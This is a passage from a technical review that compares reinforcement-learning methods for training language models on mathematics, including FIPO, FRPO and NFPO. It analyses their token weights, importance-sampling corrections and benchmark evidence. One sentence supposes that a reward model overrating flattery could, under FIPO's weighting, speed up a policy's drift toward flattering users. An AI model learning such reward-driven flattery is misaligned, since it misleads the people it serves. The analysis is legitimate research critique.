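FIPO's treatment of failed responses is also hard to reconcile with the idea that drift shows which tokens are good. After an exact mirror-descent step, the log-ratio is a scaled advantage plus a constant for the prompt, so a higher log-ratio indicates a better continuation. If FIPO's future sum had the same meaning, a token with a high sum in a failed response should receive less blame, but FIPO gives it more.

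The weight can shift blame from the harmful part of a response to the sound part, as when the model overturns its own correct result. Suppose that updates on other problems have made sound derivations more likely and needless second thoughts less likely. The future sum is then positive for most of the derivation and negative for the second thoughts. Under FIPO's formula, the derivation receives up to 20% more blame than under DAPO. The second thoughts would receive the same blame as under DAPO in the main run, and less with a lower limit of 0.8.

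Other responses can offset this if the same derivation steps occur more often in successful responses. The weight also strengthens the upward pushes on those steps, so they may still become more likely overall. But within a single failed response, the weight does not show where the mistake is. The strongest correction falls on text that the policy has become more likely to write, which is useful when that text contains the error.

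### How FIPO and FRPO treat the same signs

FRPO also sums the log-ratios of the current and later tokens, but it subtracts the sum from the advantage because its objective penalizes drift. The table compares the two methods' modified advantages when their sums have the same sign. For FIPO, it uses sums of +0.1 and −0.1 and a weight range of 0.8 to 1.2. FRPO usually adds up more drift, so the table uses sums of +10 and −10 for it, with the published β of 0.01.

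| Original advantage | Future sum | FIPO | FRPO | Compared with the original update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Positive | 1.11 | 0.90 | FIPO strengthens it, FRPO weakens it |
| +1 | Negative | 0.90 | 1.10 | FIPO weakens it, FRPO strengthens it |
| −1 | Positive | −1.11 | −1.10 | Both strengthen it |
| −1 | Negative | −0.90 | −0.90 | Both weaken it |

For failed responses, FRPO and FIPO both push against past drift. For successful responses, FRPO still does so, but FIPO favours continuations that training has already made more likely.

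Another difference is that FIPO multiplies the advantage by a weight, while FRPO subtracts a penalty from it. If two of eight responses are correct, the advantages are about +1.73 for correct responses and −0.58 for incorrect ones. A FIPO weight of 1.11 increases both magnitudes by 11%, to 1.92 and −0.64. An FRPO penalty of 0.1 changes the advantages to 1.63 and −0.68, which weakens the push toward correct responses by 6% and strengthens the push away from incorrect ones by 17%.

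These comparisons assume that both sums have the same sign, but the signs can differ because FRPO measures drift from π_ref, the frozen starting model, and FIPO measures it from π_old. Suppose the last token in a response had a probability of 0.20 under the starting model, 0.50 when the batch was sampled and 0.45 after some updates. Then FRPO's log-ratio is positive and FIPO's is negative. If the response succeeded, both methods weaken the upward push. If it failed, FRPO strengthens the downward push, while FIPO weakens it or leaves it unchanged, depending on the lower limit. In real training, the two methods can therefore agree where the table shows them opposed, and differ where it shows them agreeing.

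FIPO and FRPO use drift in opposite ways for successful responses, and the choice of anchor does not explain the difference. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) applies FRPO's formula to a reference that stays fixed for only one round of updates. It still subtracts the current and future log-ratios from the reward, so text that has become more likely during the round gets less credit. Even with an anchor as recent as π_old, drift can be a penalty or a signal, depending on the sign the designer chooses.

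FRPO's sum follows from the gradient of an explicit objective, whereas the researchers justify FIPO's weight by their interpretation of drift. The case for FIPO's weight therefore depends more on experiments.

### No signal at the first update

On the first update after each rollout, every log-ratio to π_old is still zero, so FIPO's formula gives every token a weight of 1. Weights can differ from 1 only on later updates, after training on part of the batch has moved the policy.

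In the main run, each rollout contained 8,192 responses to 512 prompts. The trainer split them into eight mini-batches of 1,024 responses and made one update with each.

| Mini-batch | Updates since the rollout | FIPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 for every token |
| Second | 1 | Reflects one update |
| Eighth | 7 | Reflects seven updates |

One response in eight was therefore trained exactly as in DAPO. For the others, the strength of the signal depended partly on when their mini-batch was processed. The same response would usually have larger log-ratios in the eighth mini-batch than in the second. FRPO avoids this dependence by computing its sums once, before it splits the rollout into mini-batches.

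The split also determines what the log-ratios measure. Each response contributed to only one update, and all 16 responses to a prompt were in the same mini-batch. So when the trainer computed a response's weights, it had not yet used any rewards from that prompt in this iteration. The weights therefore reflected how training on other prompts had changed the probability of the response's text. This can transfer useful evidence between problems, for example if a way of checking algebra has just helped on several of them, but it can also transfer interference.

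Other software reuses the same responses for several updates. kdubovikov (2026) adapted FIPO for TRL, an open-source training library, and checked the code in short runs on mathematics problems. When the trainer reused a batch, the log-ratios and future sums became nonzero and the weights moved away from 1. In this setup, a response's weight can also reflect an earlier update on that same response. If a successful response has just become more likely, its future sums will tend to be positive, and the next update will raise its probability more strongly.

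More updates per rollout give FIPO a stronger signal but also make the data more stale. The standard DAPO setup makes 16 updates per rollout. FIPO halves that number by doubling the mini-batch size, and reports that this makes training more stable. Fewer updates keep the ratios to π_old closer to 1, which also weakens the signal, because FIPO derives it only from those ratios.

The rule that the first update has no signal has one exception. If a trainer takes π_old's probabilities from the software that generated the responses, small numerical differences between that software and the training software can make the log-ratios nonzero before any update. The first weights would then reflect this mismatch rather than anything the model had learned. The FIPO paper mentions such mismatches as one cause of excessive values in the future sum.

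### Feedback from the optimiser's own moves

Under FIPO's formula, recent updates also affect the strength of the next ones, whether or not the recent updates were right. Log-ratios reflect chance and updates for other prompts, and Yang, Luo and colleagues found that even a single training step moves the probabilities of many likely tokens in the wrong direction. Drift over one to seven updates can therefore include many changes that the rewards did not justify.

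In successful responses, this feedback reinforces itself. Suppose two methods always solve a problem and a third always fails. By chance, earlier mini-batches contained more successful uses of the first method, so its typical wording has become more likely and the second method's less likely. Correct responses by either method have the same advantage, but those using the first may get a weight of 1.2 and those using the second a weight of 1. With a lower limit of 0.8, the second method's weight could fall to 0.8, and the first method would be reinforced 50% more strongly than the second. The next rollout would then contain more uses of the first method, although both earn the same reward.

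In failed responses, the feedback works in the opposite direction. If chance has made a bad method more likely, its future sums are positive and the weight strengthens the push to make it less likely. This helps to correct the earlier drift, provided that enough of the method's responses fail. But the correction can destabilize training when it has no limit, as in the collapse near step 70, which the researchers traced to extreme tokens in failed responses.

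A wrong move therefore does not automatically grow. Suppose a token has become more likely by chance, has no effect on whether the answer is correct, and gets a weight of 1.1 wherever it appears. If it appears in equal numbers of responses with advantages of +1 and −1, the stronger upward and downward pushes cancel. The weighting changes the average direction only if the token's weight differs between successful and failed responses, which can happen because their later text differs. If the weight averages 1.2 in successes and 1.0 in failures, the token gets a net upward push even though its average advantage is zero.

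That push may be justified if recent training has improved the text that follows the token, because the policy may now succeed from that point more often than the rollout rewards suggest. But the weights would be the same if the updates had only made the wording of those successful responses more common. The future sum contains only changes in probability, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases.

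The clip on the FIPO weight limits this feedback on each update, and each new rollout resets the log-ratios to zero, but neither limits the total drift over a run. A preference that the weights strengthened in one iteration remains when the next iteration copies the model into π_old. With no KL penalty to pull the policy back towards its starting point, any correction has to come from the rewards of later responses.

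## FIPO: what the experiments show

The main test of *FIPO* compared it with DAPO on Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from 2024. Both runs used DAPO's 17,000 mathematics problems, 16 responses per prompt, the same learning rate, a limit of 20,480 tokens per response and a KL coefficient of 0. Each trained model then answered the AIME problems 32 times. The table gives the results in percent.

| Measure | DAPO, AIME 2024 | FIPO, AIME 2024 | DAPO, AIME 2025 | FIPO, AIME 2025 |
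|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50 | 56 | 38 | 43 |
| Most common answer is correct | 60 | 73 | 47 | 50 |
| At least one answer is correct | 80 | 83 | 63 | 67 |

FIPO's average accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 58% and settled near 56%. With 30 problems per competition, the gains in the last row amount to one extra problem per year. FIPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. The researchers think RL without outside knowledge or tools can do little more than that.

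These scores were competitive for their base model, which DeepSeek had trained to 47%, but newer models have scored higher. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 70.7% on AIME 2024 before any further training. Qwen3-4B has an eighth as many parameters as FIPO's base model, although its developers had already trained it to reason at length. FIPO's result is therefore interesting mainly as a comparison with DAPO.

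FIPO's responses also grew to an average of more than 10,000 tokens, while DAPO's levelled off at about 4,000. The shortest responses grew along with the longest, so the higher average is not due to a few extreme cases. In the published examples, the untrained model outlines a solution without carrying it out, and the DAPO model solves the problem once and stops. The FIPO model later learns to check its result by a second method, and eventually to recheck the arithmetic line by line.

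### The smaller model and the ablations

The researchers did most of their early testing on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives each run's best average accuracy in percent. The main FIPO run used a weight range of 0.8 to 1.2, a half-life of 32 tokens and the mask for extreme ratios. Each later row changes one of these settings.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 22 | 18 |
| DAPO | 36 | 18 |
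| FIPO, main settings | 40 | 19 |
| Weight range 1 to 1.2 | 36 | 19 |
| No mask for extreme ratios | 38 | 21 |
| Half-life of 8 tokens | 40 | 17 |
| Half-life of 128 tokens | 39 | 21 |
| Half-life of 256 tokens | 42 | 16 |

On a smaller model, FIPO did no better than DAPO on AIME 2024 when its weights were limited to a range of 1 to 1.2, which can only strengthen updates. Yet the 32B run used the same range. The researchers explain that this range keeps raising the policy's entropy, which helps a large model explore but adds harmful noise to a small one. That may be right, but they give no scores for the 32B model with the wider range. The ms-swift version of FIPO uses 1 to 1.2 by default for models of any size.

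The mask raised accuracy on one year's competition and lowered it on the other's, and the average over both is 29.5% with or without it. The 32B run, which collapsed when the future sum had no safeguards, is better evidence for the mask.

The half-life also made little difference. Averaged over both years, the four settings scored between 28.5% and 30%, with no clear trend. The shortest half-life kept the weights close to 1, so training was nearly the same as without them. That run still reached 40% on AIME 2024, four points above DAPO.

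Other changes may explain part of the gain at this size. The FIPO runs sampled 32 responses per prompt, compared with 16 for DAPO, and used larger mini-batches and a higher length limit. The researchers had increased the number of responses because early runs were volatile and the gains did not recur reliably. A DAPO run with the same settings would show how much the weight itself contributed, but *FIPO* does not include one.

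### What else differed from DAPO

The 32B comparison has a similar problem, because FIPO's mini-batches were twice as large as DAPO's. When the researchers tried FIPO with mini-batches of DAPO's size, the results were hard to reproduce. Response length often stopped growing, and removing the penalty for overly long responses did not help. One run succeeded and peaked at about 60% on AIME 2024.

Their explanation is that larger mini-batches keep the policy closer to π_old, so clipping removes fewer tokens from training and responses can keep growing. This explanation doesn't depend on FIPO's weight. DAPO's plateau at 4,000 tokens may also come partly from its smaller mini-batches, since FIPO often stalled under the same conditions. The successful FIPO run beat DAPO by about ten points with the same mini-batch size, which is some evidence for FIPO, but it was the only one of several attempts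 to succeed.

Chance could also account for some of the difference. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO three times, changing only the order of the prompts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 averaged 22.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points. If runs of the 32B model varied as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, which is more than FIPO's gain of 6. The gain on AIME 2025 does not rule out chance, because it comes from the same two trained models. Larger models may vary less between runs, but testing that would require repeated runs.

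Larger updates are another possible cause, since FIPO's weights in the main run averaged more than 1. Zhao and colleagues make this less likely by proving that multiplying every gradient by the same constant has no lasting effect under Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. However, FIPO's weights vary between mini-batches and can differ between successful and failed responses. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response would test whether it matters which tokens receive them.

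Even if the weight caused the gain, it might not have done so by favoring good reasoning. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives a similar product of future probability ratios as a correction to PPO's objective, without treating drift as a sign of good reasoning.

Since neither run had a KL penalty, the experiment also can't show whether drift is more useful for weighting advantages or as a penalty. Testing that would take at least four runs with otherwise identical settings, one with neither term, one with only the weighting, one with only the penalty and one with both. FRPO's experiments test drift as a penalty, but they use different models and five responses per prompt, so comparing the two papers' scores wouldn't settle this.

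### Longer answers as a rival explanation

The FIPO model used about 2.5 times as many tokens per answer as the DAPO model. Extra tokens give a model room to check its work, so the longer answers could explain FIPO's higher accuracy, regardless of what made them longer. Accuracy and length rose together throughout FIPO's training, but this doesn't show which caused the other.

Two experiments suggest that longer responses alone do little for accuracy. One raised the upper clipping limit to 1.4, and the other allowed responses of up to 25,000 tokens. Both changes made FIPO's responses grow quickly early in training, but accuracy improved little. The extra text included repetition, irrelevant formatting and attempts at self-checking before the model could reliably carry out a single step. Qwen Pilot adds that Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained the same base model with PPO, also reached response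 lengths of about 10,000 tokens but did no better than DAPO.

On the 7B model, FIPO beat DAPO although responses stayed near 1,200 tokens. The two runs also differed in other settings, so this isn't good evidence that FIPO helps in ways other than lengthening responses.

None of these results shows that the 32B model would have improved without longer answers. The published votes use 32 answers from each model, but two FIPO answers contain about as many tokens as five DAPO answers, so FIPO uses many more tokens. A fairer test would give both models the same number of tokens and take a separate vote over the answers each model could produce within that limit.

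The researchers tracked the average advantage per token to explain why FIPO's responses kept getting longer. Suppose a correct response has 6,000 tokens with advantage +1 and a wrong one has 4,000 tokens with advantage −1. The average is then +0.2, and it would be −0.2 if the lengths were reversed. This average rose during FIPO's training and fell during DAPO's, so FIPO's correct responses were getting longer relative to its wrong ones. The researchers describe a cycle in which longer correct reasoning receives more positive credit, which encourages even longer reasoning. The measurements are consistent with that account, but they do not show that FIPO's weight started the cycle.

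### Mathematics only

All of FIPO's tests used mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The researchers do not expect the gains to carry over to coding or symbolic logic without training in those areas.

The reward in FIPO's experiments depends only on correct answers and length, so they don't show how the method behaves with a learned reward model, which would be a harder test. If the reward model overrates flattery, for example, and training has started to make the policy flatter more, FIPO's weight could speed up that change, with no KL penalty to limit it.

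### Independent comparisons

Independent tests of FIPO have used smaller models. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) includes it as a baseline on 14 sets of contest problems. On Qwen3-4B-Base, FIPO was more accurate than GRPO on 12 sets, and its average accuracy across all 14 was 2.7 points higher. On a smaller model, it was more accurate on only five sets, and its average was 0.3 points lower. These results support a benefit over GRPO at one model size, but they do not show how FIPO compares with DAPO. The researchers were also testing their own method, so they had less reason to tune FIPO carefully.

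A gain like FIPO's on the 7B model is possible without drift. In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with larger advantages for tokens where the policy's entropy was high and smaller ones where it was low. Their method scored 39.8% on AIME 2024 and 17.2% on AIME 2025, compared with 35.7% and 17.1% for DAPO. FIPO's gains over DAPO were 4 points and 1 point. The two studies used different training data and sampling settings, so we can't tell from their scores which method is better.

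### Token weights under one recipe

Zhao and colleagues compared several token weights on Qwen3-8B-Base, using DAPO's problems and 400 training steps. They did not test FIPO, but their study includes controls that FIPO's experiments lack.

Zhao and colleagues start by defining the forking value of a position, which measures how much the choice of token there matters. It is the variance in the chance of success across the tokens the policy might choose. In the earlier example, a response begins with A or B, each half the time, and succeeds 60% of the time after A and 10% after B, so the forking value of the opening is 0.25² = 0.0625. The overall success rate is 35%, so the variance of the reward is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected forking values along a response add up to the variance of the reward. The opening therefore accounts for 27% of that variance and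 the later tokens for the rest.

Measuring forking values requires many continuations from each position, which is too expensive to do throughout training. Zhao and colleagues measured them on a sample of responses and found that uncertain positions held most of the total. In correct responses, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy held half of it. Their method, CreditFilter, ranks the tokens of each response by entropy and multiplies each advantage by

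$$w=\max\!\big(2^{-q/\lambda},\,\varepsilon\big),$$

where q is the token's rank as a fraction of the response. In correct responses λ is 0.10 and ε is 0.1, so the weight falls from about 1 for the most uncertain token to 0.5 a tenth of the way down the ranking, and never goes below 0.1. In wrong responses, λ is 0.14 and there is no minimum. The method also reduces positive advantages on easy prompts and returns to uniform weights when the policy's average entropy is very high.

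The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three late checkpoints of one run per method.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.3 | 26.3 | 18.4 |
| DAPO | 83.0 | 24.4 | 17.7 |
| SC-GRPO (self-conditioned KL) | 83.8 | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| STARE (weights based on surprise) | 82.4 | 18.9 | 15.6 |
| Only the 20% of tokens with highest entropy | 82.7 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
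| CreditFilter | 87.6 | 33.8 | 27.7 |
| CreditFilter with random ranks | 84.9 | 25.5 | 21.7 |
| CreditFilter with reversed ranks | 69.4 | 17.6 | 11.9 |

SC-GRPO is the closest of these methods to a drift weight, because it also compares two sets of token probabilities. But both sets come from the same policy, with and without one of its own solutions as context, so the difference does not measure change during training. SC-GRPO scored about the same as GRPO and DAPO. A weight based on KL divergence is therefore not automatically useful, though this result does not show how a weight based on real drift would perform.

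Weighting tokens by random rank improved on DAPO by 1 to 4 points, so uneven weights can help even when they carry no information about the tokens. CreditFilter's actual ranks improved on DAPO by 5 to 10 points. Most of that gain therefore depended on which tokens received the weight. A similar control for FIPO would show whether its future sums select useful tokens.

CreditFilter also led DAPO in the runs with three different prompt orders, by an average of 10.5 points on AIME 2024. Its responses were longer, so it trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO in the same number of steps, which could have explained its lead. But Zhao and colleagues found that CreditFilter still led when both methods had trained on the same number of tokens.

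They also measured how the weights affected drift by training for five more steps from three checkpoints of a CreditFilter run, with either CreditFilter's weights or uniform ones. CreditFilter's weights moved the policy 1.4 to 2.3 times as far from the checkpoint in KL divergence, although the model's parameters moved no further. The weighting that gave better scores thus caused more drift from these checkpoints, but from a DAPO checkpoint it caused slightly less drift than uniform weights.

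### Giving sensitive tokens less weight

He, Wu and Wang studied a different log-ratio from FIPO's and concluded that tokens with large changes in log-probability should get less weight. They kept a response fixed, added a verdict on it to the prompt, and measured how much each token's log-probability changed. They used one verdict that described the solution as correct and brilliant, and another that described it as wrong and incoherent. If the changes showed which tokens deserved credit, the two verdicts should usually have changed a token's log-probability in opposite directions.

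In 400 responses to DAPO problems, 91% to 96% of the tokens that moved by more than 0.05 under both verdicts moved in the same direction. The most affected tokens were often words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while digits and mathematical operators hardly changed. He, Wu and Wang therefore take the size of a change to measure sensitivity to the prompt, not the token's value.

Counterfactual sensitivity credit reallocation (CSCR) takes the larger of a token's two changes and ignores its sign. Tokens with a change below 0.05 keep a weight of 1. A change of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.92, and a change of 0.5 gives 0.80, which is close to the minimum. The trainer then rescales the weights to average 1 over the response, so every update keeps its direction and the response keeps its total credit.

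CSCR raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy on five mathematics contests to 53.7%, compared with 49.0% for GRPO. Qwen3-4B scored 73.3% with CSCR and 71.2% with GRPO. Both models had learned to write long reasoning before this training, unlike the base model in FIPO's main experiment.

The researchers also tried putting the correct answer in the prompt and using the direction of each large change to decide whether to push the token up or down. Training collapsed within about 30 updates, even when this reversed the direction for only 1.5% of tokens. The model ended up repeating words such as "the" and "but". FIPO cannot fail in this way because its weights are always positive.

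In another test, more relevant to FIPO, the researchers gave sensitive tokens slightly more weight instead of slightly less. This still outperformed GRPO, though by less than CSCR did. Stronger changes in either direction worked poorly, and strong reductions caused a collapse. Meng and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with actual drift from π_old, and found that raising or lowering the weight of the most changed tokens helped about equally. A modest gain from a token weight is therefore weak evidence that the weight identifies the right tokens, unless the opposite weighting does clearly worse.

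### Checking whether the last update helped

FIPO has no way to tell useful drift from mistakes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, add a check based on reward. After each update, their method, PIPO, samples a new batch and compares its average reward μ_t with the average over the previous eight batches:

$$\xi_t=\frac{\mu_t-\mu_{\mathrm{past}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{past}}},$$

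where σ_past is the standard deviation of those eight averages. The trainer then makes a second update on the old batch, multiplying its original advantages by ξ if ξ is positive and by 0.1ξ if it is negative. Suppose the past batches averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A new average of 0.53 gives a multiplier of 1.5, which reinforces the last update. An average of 0.47 gives −0.15, which partly reverses it.

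The researchers added PIPO to PPO, GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a GRPO variant. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.9 to 2.8 points. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on programming and tool use, where the averages rose by 0.7 to 2.1 points.

PIPO worked best when it responded mildly to falls in reward. With GRPO on the 4B model, the average mathematics score was 43.9% without PIPO and 46.1% with it. The score was 44.7% when PIPO ignored falls in reward and 44.5% when it reversed updates at full strength. A fall in reward may mean only that the new batch contained harder problems, so reversing the whole update can discard useful learning.

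The check also compares the new batch's average reward with the average over several older policies, not with that of the policy just before the update. Suppose the average reward rises by 0.01 from each batch to the next across eight past batches, and the latest update changes nothing. The new average is still 0.035 above the past average, which gives a multiplier of 1.43. PIPO would therefore reinforce an update that had no effect. Some of PIPO's benefit may come from training on each batch a second time.

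PIPO applies one multiplier to the entire batch, so it cannot be used to identify which tokens helped. Its test also cannot filter FIPO's signal directly, because the test requires new responses from the updated policy, which are generated after FIPO has already used the drift.

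## NFPO: the same future ratios as a correction for stale data

FIPO penalizes a token more when the failed text after it has become more likely. This makes sense if the weight corrects for stale data, but is odd if drift is a sign of good reasoning. The current policy writes the failing text more often than the rollout policy did, so the stored responses understate the harm done by the token that leads to it. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a May 2026 paper by Yoon, Kang and colleagues, derives a weight much like FIPO's as a correction for stale data and calls the method N-Step Forward-Trace Policy Optimization (NFPO).

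### Importance sampling for the rest of a response

GRPO's ratio ρ is an importance-sampling weight for a single token. Importance sampling can also correct for changes in the probability of the rest of the response, by multiplying each stored reward by the continuation's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy.

Suppose that after a certain opening, the rollout policy used a sound method half the time and a faulty one otherwise, so half of its responses succeeded. Updates have since raised the sound method's share to 60%, but the stored responses still have a success rate of 50%. Weighting the successes by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and the failures by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 gives 60%, the current policy's success rate after that opening.

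For a language model, the weight for the rest of a response is the product of the probability ratios of the remaining tokens. PPO and GRPO omit this product and use only the current token's ratio ρ. They correct for how often the current policy chooses that token, but they still evaluate it using continuations that the old policy wrote. In the example, they would value the opening at 50%.

### The policy-improvement identity

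Let J(π) be the average reward of policy π, R(y) the reward of response y, and T the length of the response. The exact gain from replacing the rollout policy with the current one is

$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\,\Gamma_{t+1}\Big],\qquad \Gamma_{t+1}=\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\rho_j.$$

The factor ρ_t − 1 is the relative change in the probability of token t. The factor Γ, which Yoon and colleagues call the forward trace, adjusts the reward as if the current policy had generated everything after that token.

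The proof replaces the old policy with the current one a token at a time. For a response of three tokens, it uses the equation

$$\rho_1\rho_2\rho_3-1=(\rho_1-1)\rho_2\rho_3+(\rho_2-1)\rho_3+(\rho_3-1).$$

In the three-token example from earlier sections, the ratios to π_old are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9, so the whole response has become 1.08 times as likely. The forward traces are 1.08, 0.90 and 1. The three terms on the right are 0, 0.18 and −0.10, which add up to the correct change of 0.08. Without the forward traces, the terms would be 0, 0.20 and −0.10, and the sum would be 0.10.

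*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* had already derived this identity in February 2026. It placed the future ratios in an error term and kept that term small by limiting drift. Yoon and colleagues instead put some of the ratios back into the objective.

### How many future ratios to keep

NFPO multiplies only the next N − 1 ratios. With N = 1 there is no forward trace, as in PPO and GRPO, and with N = T the objective matches the identity exactly.

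Keeping more ratios reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier. Suppose each ratio is independently 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability. The product of these ratios has a mean of 1 however many there are, but its standard deviation is 0.17 for 3 ratios, 1.3 for 100 and about 145 for 1,000. A few responses with very large weights would then dominate the gradient.

Yoon and colleagues express this trade-off as a lower bound on the true improvement. With probability at least 1 − α,

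$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})\ \ge\ \hat L^{(N)}-2\xi(T-N)(T-N+1)D^2-B_N\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\alpha)}{G}},$$

$$B_N=\xi\,\varepsilon\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1+\varepsilon)^{\min(N-1,\,T-t)}.$$

The first term is the improvement estimated from G responses with the shortened forward trace. The second term penalizes the missing ratios and shrinks as N grows, while the third penalizes sampling noise and increases with N. The constant ξ is the largest possible reward, and ε is the largest distance of any ratio from 1. D measures drift as the total probability moved between tokens at the position where the most has moved. At position 3 of the example, 0.08 of the probability has moved.

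The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but gives little guidance on the best N. For a response of 1,000 tokens, raising N from 1 to 4 reduces the bias penalty by only 0.6% but increases the noise penalty by about 73% when ε = 0.2. If D is 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bias penalty is about 200 for both values of N, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The researchers also tested the idea on a toy problem in which a policy writes seven letters, each a, b or c. It succeeds if the sequence contains a, b, c, a, b, c in that order, with or without another letter in between. The old policy picks the next letter it needs with probability 0.5, and the new policy with probability 0.8. Their true success rates are 6.3% and 57.7%. The table gives the exact values from the N-step formula in this setting.

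| N | Estimated success rate of the new policy | Standard deviation of an estimate from one response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.472 | 1.73 |
| 7 | 0.577 | 2.27 |

The formula captures less than half of the improvement with N = 1 and is exactly right on average with N = 7. However, an estimate from a single response is about three times as noisy with N = 7.

### How the weight differs from FIPO's

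Without its discount, mask and clipping, FIPO's weight is the product of the ratios from the current token to the end. NFPO's forward trace starts one token later, but NFPO also multiplies it by the current token's ratio, so its total factor equals FIPO's weight. FIPO multiplies its weight by the current ratio too, and so counts that ratio twice. Except for this extra ratio, undiscounted FIPO is NFPO with N = T, as Yoon and colleagues describe it.

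FIPO discounts each later ratio by raising it to a power that shrinks with distance, whereas NFPO uses the next few ratios in full and ignores the rest.

NFPO's update is not exact even with N = T, because Yoon and colleagues treat the forward trace as a constant when computing the gradient, for numerical stability. Differentiating the whole identity would multiply every token's gradient by the ratio of the complete response, which includes the ratios of earlier tokens. Those earlier ratios account for how often the current policy would reach that token's position.

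CTPO, the method in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), corrects for the earlier tokens instead, by multiplying the ratios from the start of the response up to the current token. The table compares the factors, other than the advantage, that multiply each token's gradient before any clipping.

| Token | GRPO | NFPO, N = T | FIPO, no discount or mask | CTPO | Exact |
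|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

NFPO is exact for the first token because no tokens come before it. In this response it is also exact for token 2, but only because token 1's ratio happens to be 1. CTPO is exact for the last token, since no tokens follow it.

With one reward per response, an exact correction needs both the earlier and the later ratios. Zhang, Ye and colleagues argue that later ratios add only noise because they average 1, but their proof assumes an advantage that already reflects how well the current policy would do after each token. In practice, CTPO uses the reward of a response that the old policy finished, as GRPO does. In the example with the two methods, the weights of 1.2 and 0.8 average 1, yet they change the estimated success rate from 50% to 60%.

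### Experiments on two Qwen3 models

Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition problems with N = 4, and Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO's problems with N = 8. They made four updates per batch and used no KL penalty. To control noise, they limited each ratio in the forward trace to between 1/3 and 3, and the trace itself to between 0.8 and 1.4.

The main baseline is DPPO, the method from *Rethinking the Trust Region*. DPPO ignores a token based on how much probability has moved rather than on the token's ratio. NFPO adds the forward trace to DPPO. The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven mathematics benchmarks.

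| Model | Before RL | GRPO | DPPO | NFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 16.2 | 26.4 | 27.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 25.4 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |

The comparison with DPPO isolates the effect of the forward trace, which added 2.8 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one. The 8B model improved on six of the seven benchmarks, but some of that gain could be due to chance, because AIME scores for the same base model varied widely across Zhao and colleagues' DAPO runs. An average over seven benchmarks should vary less, but perhaps not enough to rule out chance for a gain of 1.4 points.

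The researchers also varied N for the 1.7B model.

| N | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 (DPPO) | 27.9 |
| 2 | 28.4 |
| 4 | 30.7 |
| 8 | 30.1 |
| 16 | 29.6 |

This fits the predicted trade-off, but the evidence for N = 4 in particular is weak. N = 4 led on only four of the seven benchmarks, and the averages for N = 4, 8 and 16 are within 1.1 points of each other.

The gain also depends on how training limits drift. With ordinary PPO clipping in place of DPPO's rule, NFPO averaged 26.6%, almost the same as GRPO's 26.4%. The forward trace therefore added almost nothing with this kind of clipping, which FIPO also uses.

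Yoon and colleagues compared NFPO and FIPO directly on the 1.7B model, and NFPO did better. They do not attribute the difference to a single cause, since the two methods differ in how they limit drift as well as in their weights. Changing only the drift limit lowered NFPO's score by 4.1 points, so the comparison is weak evidence about which weight is better.

### Which tokens the forward trace affects

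The researchers analysed about 3.4 million tokens from NFPO training to see what the forward trace does. They define correction strength as the average distance of a token's factor from 1.

| Tokens | Ratio alone | Ratio times forward trace |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.028 | 0.072 |
| Reasoning words, such as "since" and "wait" | 0.053 | 0.108 |
| Numbers and operators | 0.018 | 0.055 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that NFPO concentrates its corrections on reasoning words. These words receive the largest corrections, but the forward trace spreads the corrections more evenly. The correction strength on reasoning words is 1.9 times the average with the ratio alone and 1.5 times with the trace.

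In one of the researchers' examples, a correct response contains the words "Since the pattern repeats every 3 exponents". The tokens from "Since" to "3" had barely changed in probability, but all received the maximum weight of 1.4 because the next token, the first part of "exponents", had become 2.6 times as likely. The researchers interpret the high weights as support for a step in the argument, but the same weights would result if training had merely made the word "exponents" more likely there.

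The forward trace also smooths the weights. The share of neighbouring token pairs with factors on opposite sides of 1 fell from 20.2% to 10.1%. Neighbouring tokens share most of their future ratios, so this smoothing would occur whether or not the ratios were useful. If smoother updates make training steadier, some of NFPO's gain could come from smoothing rather than from better correction or credit assignment.

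### Correction or credit assignment?

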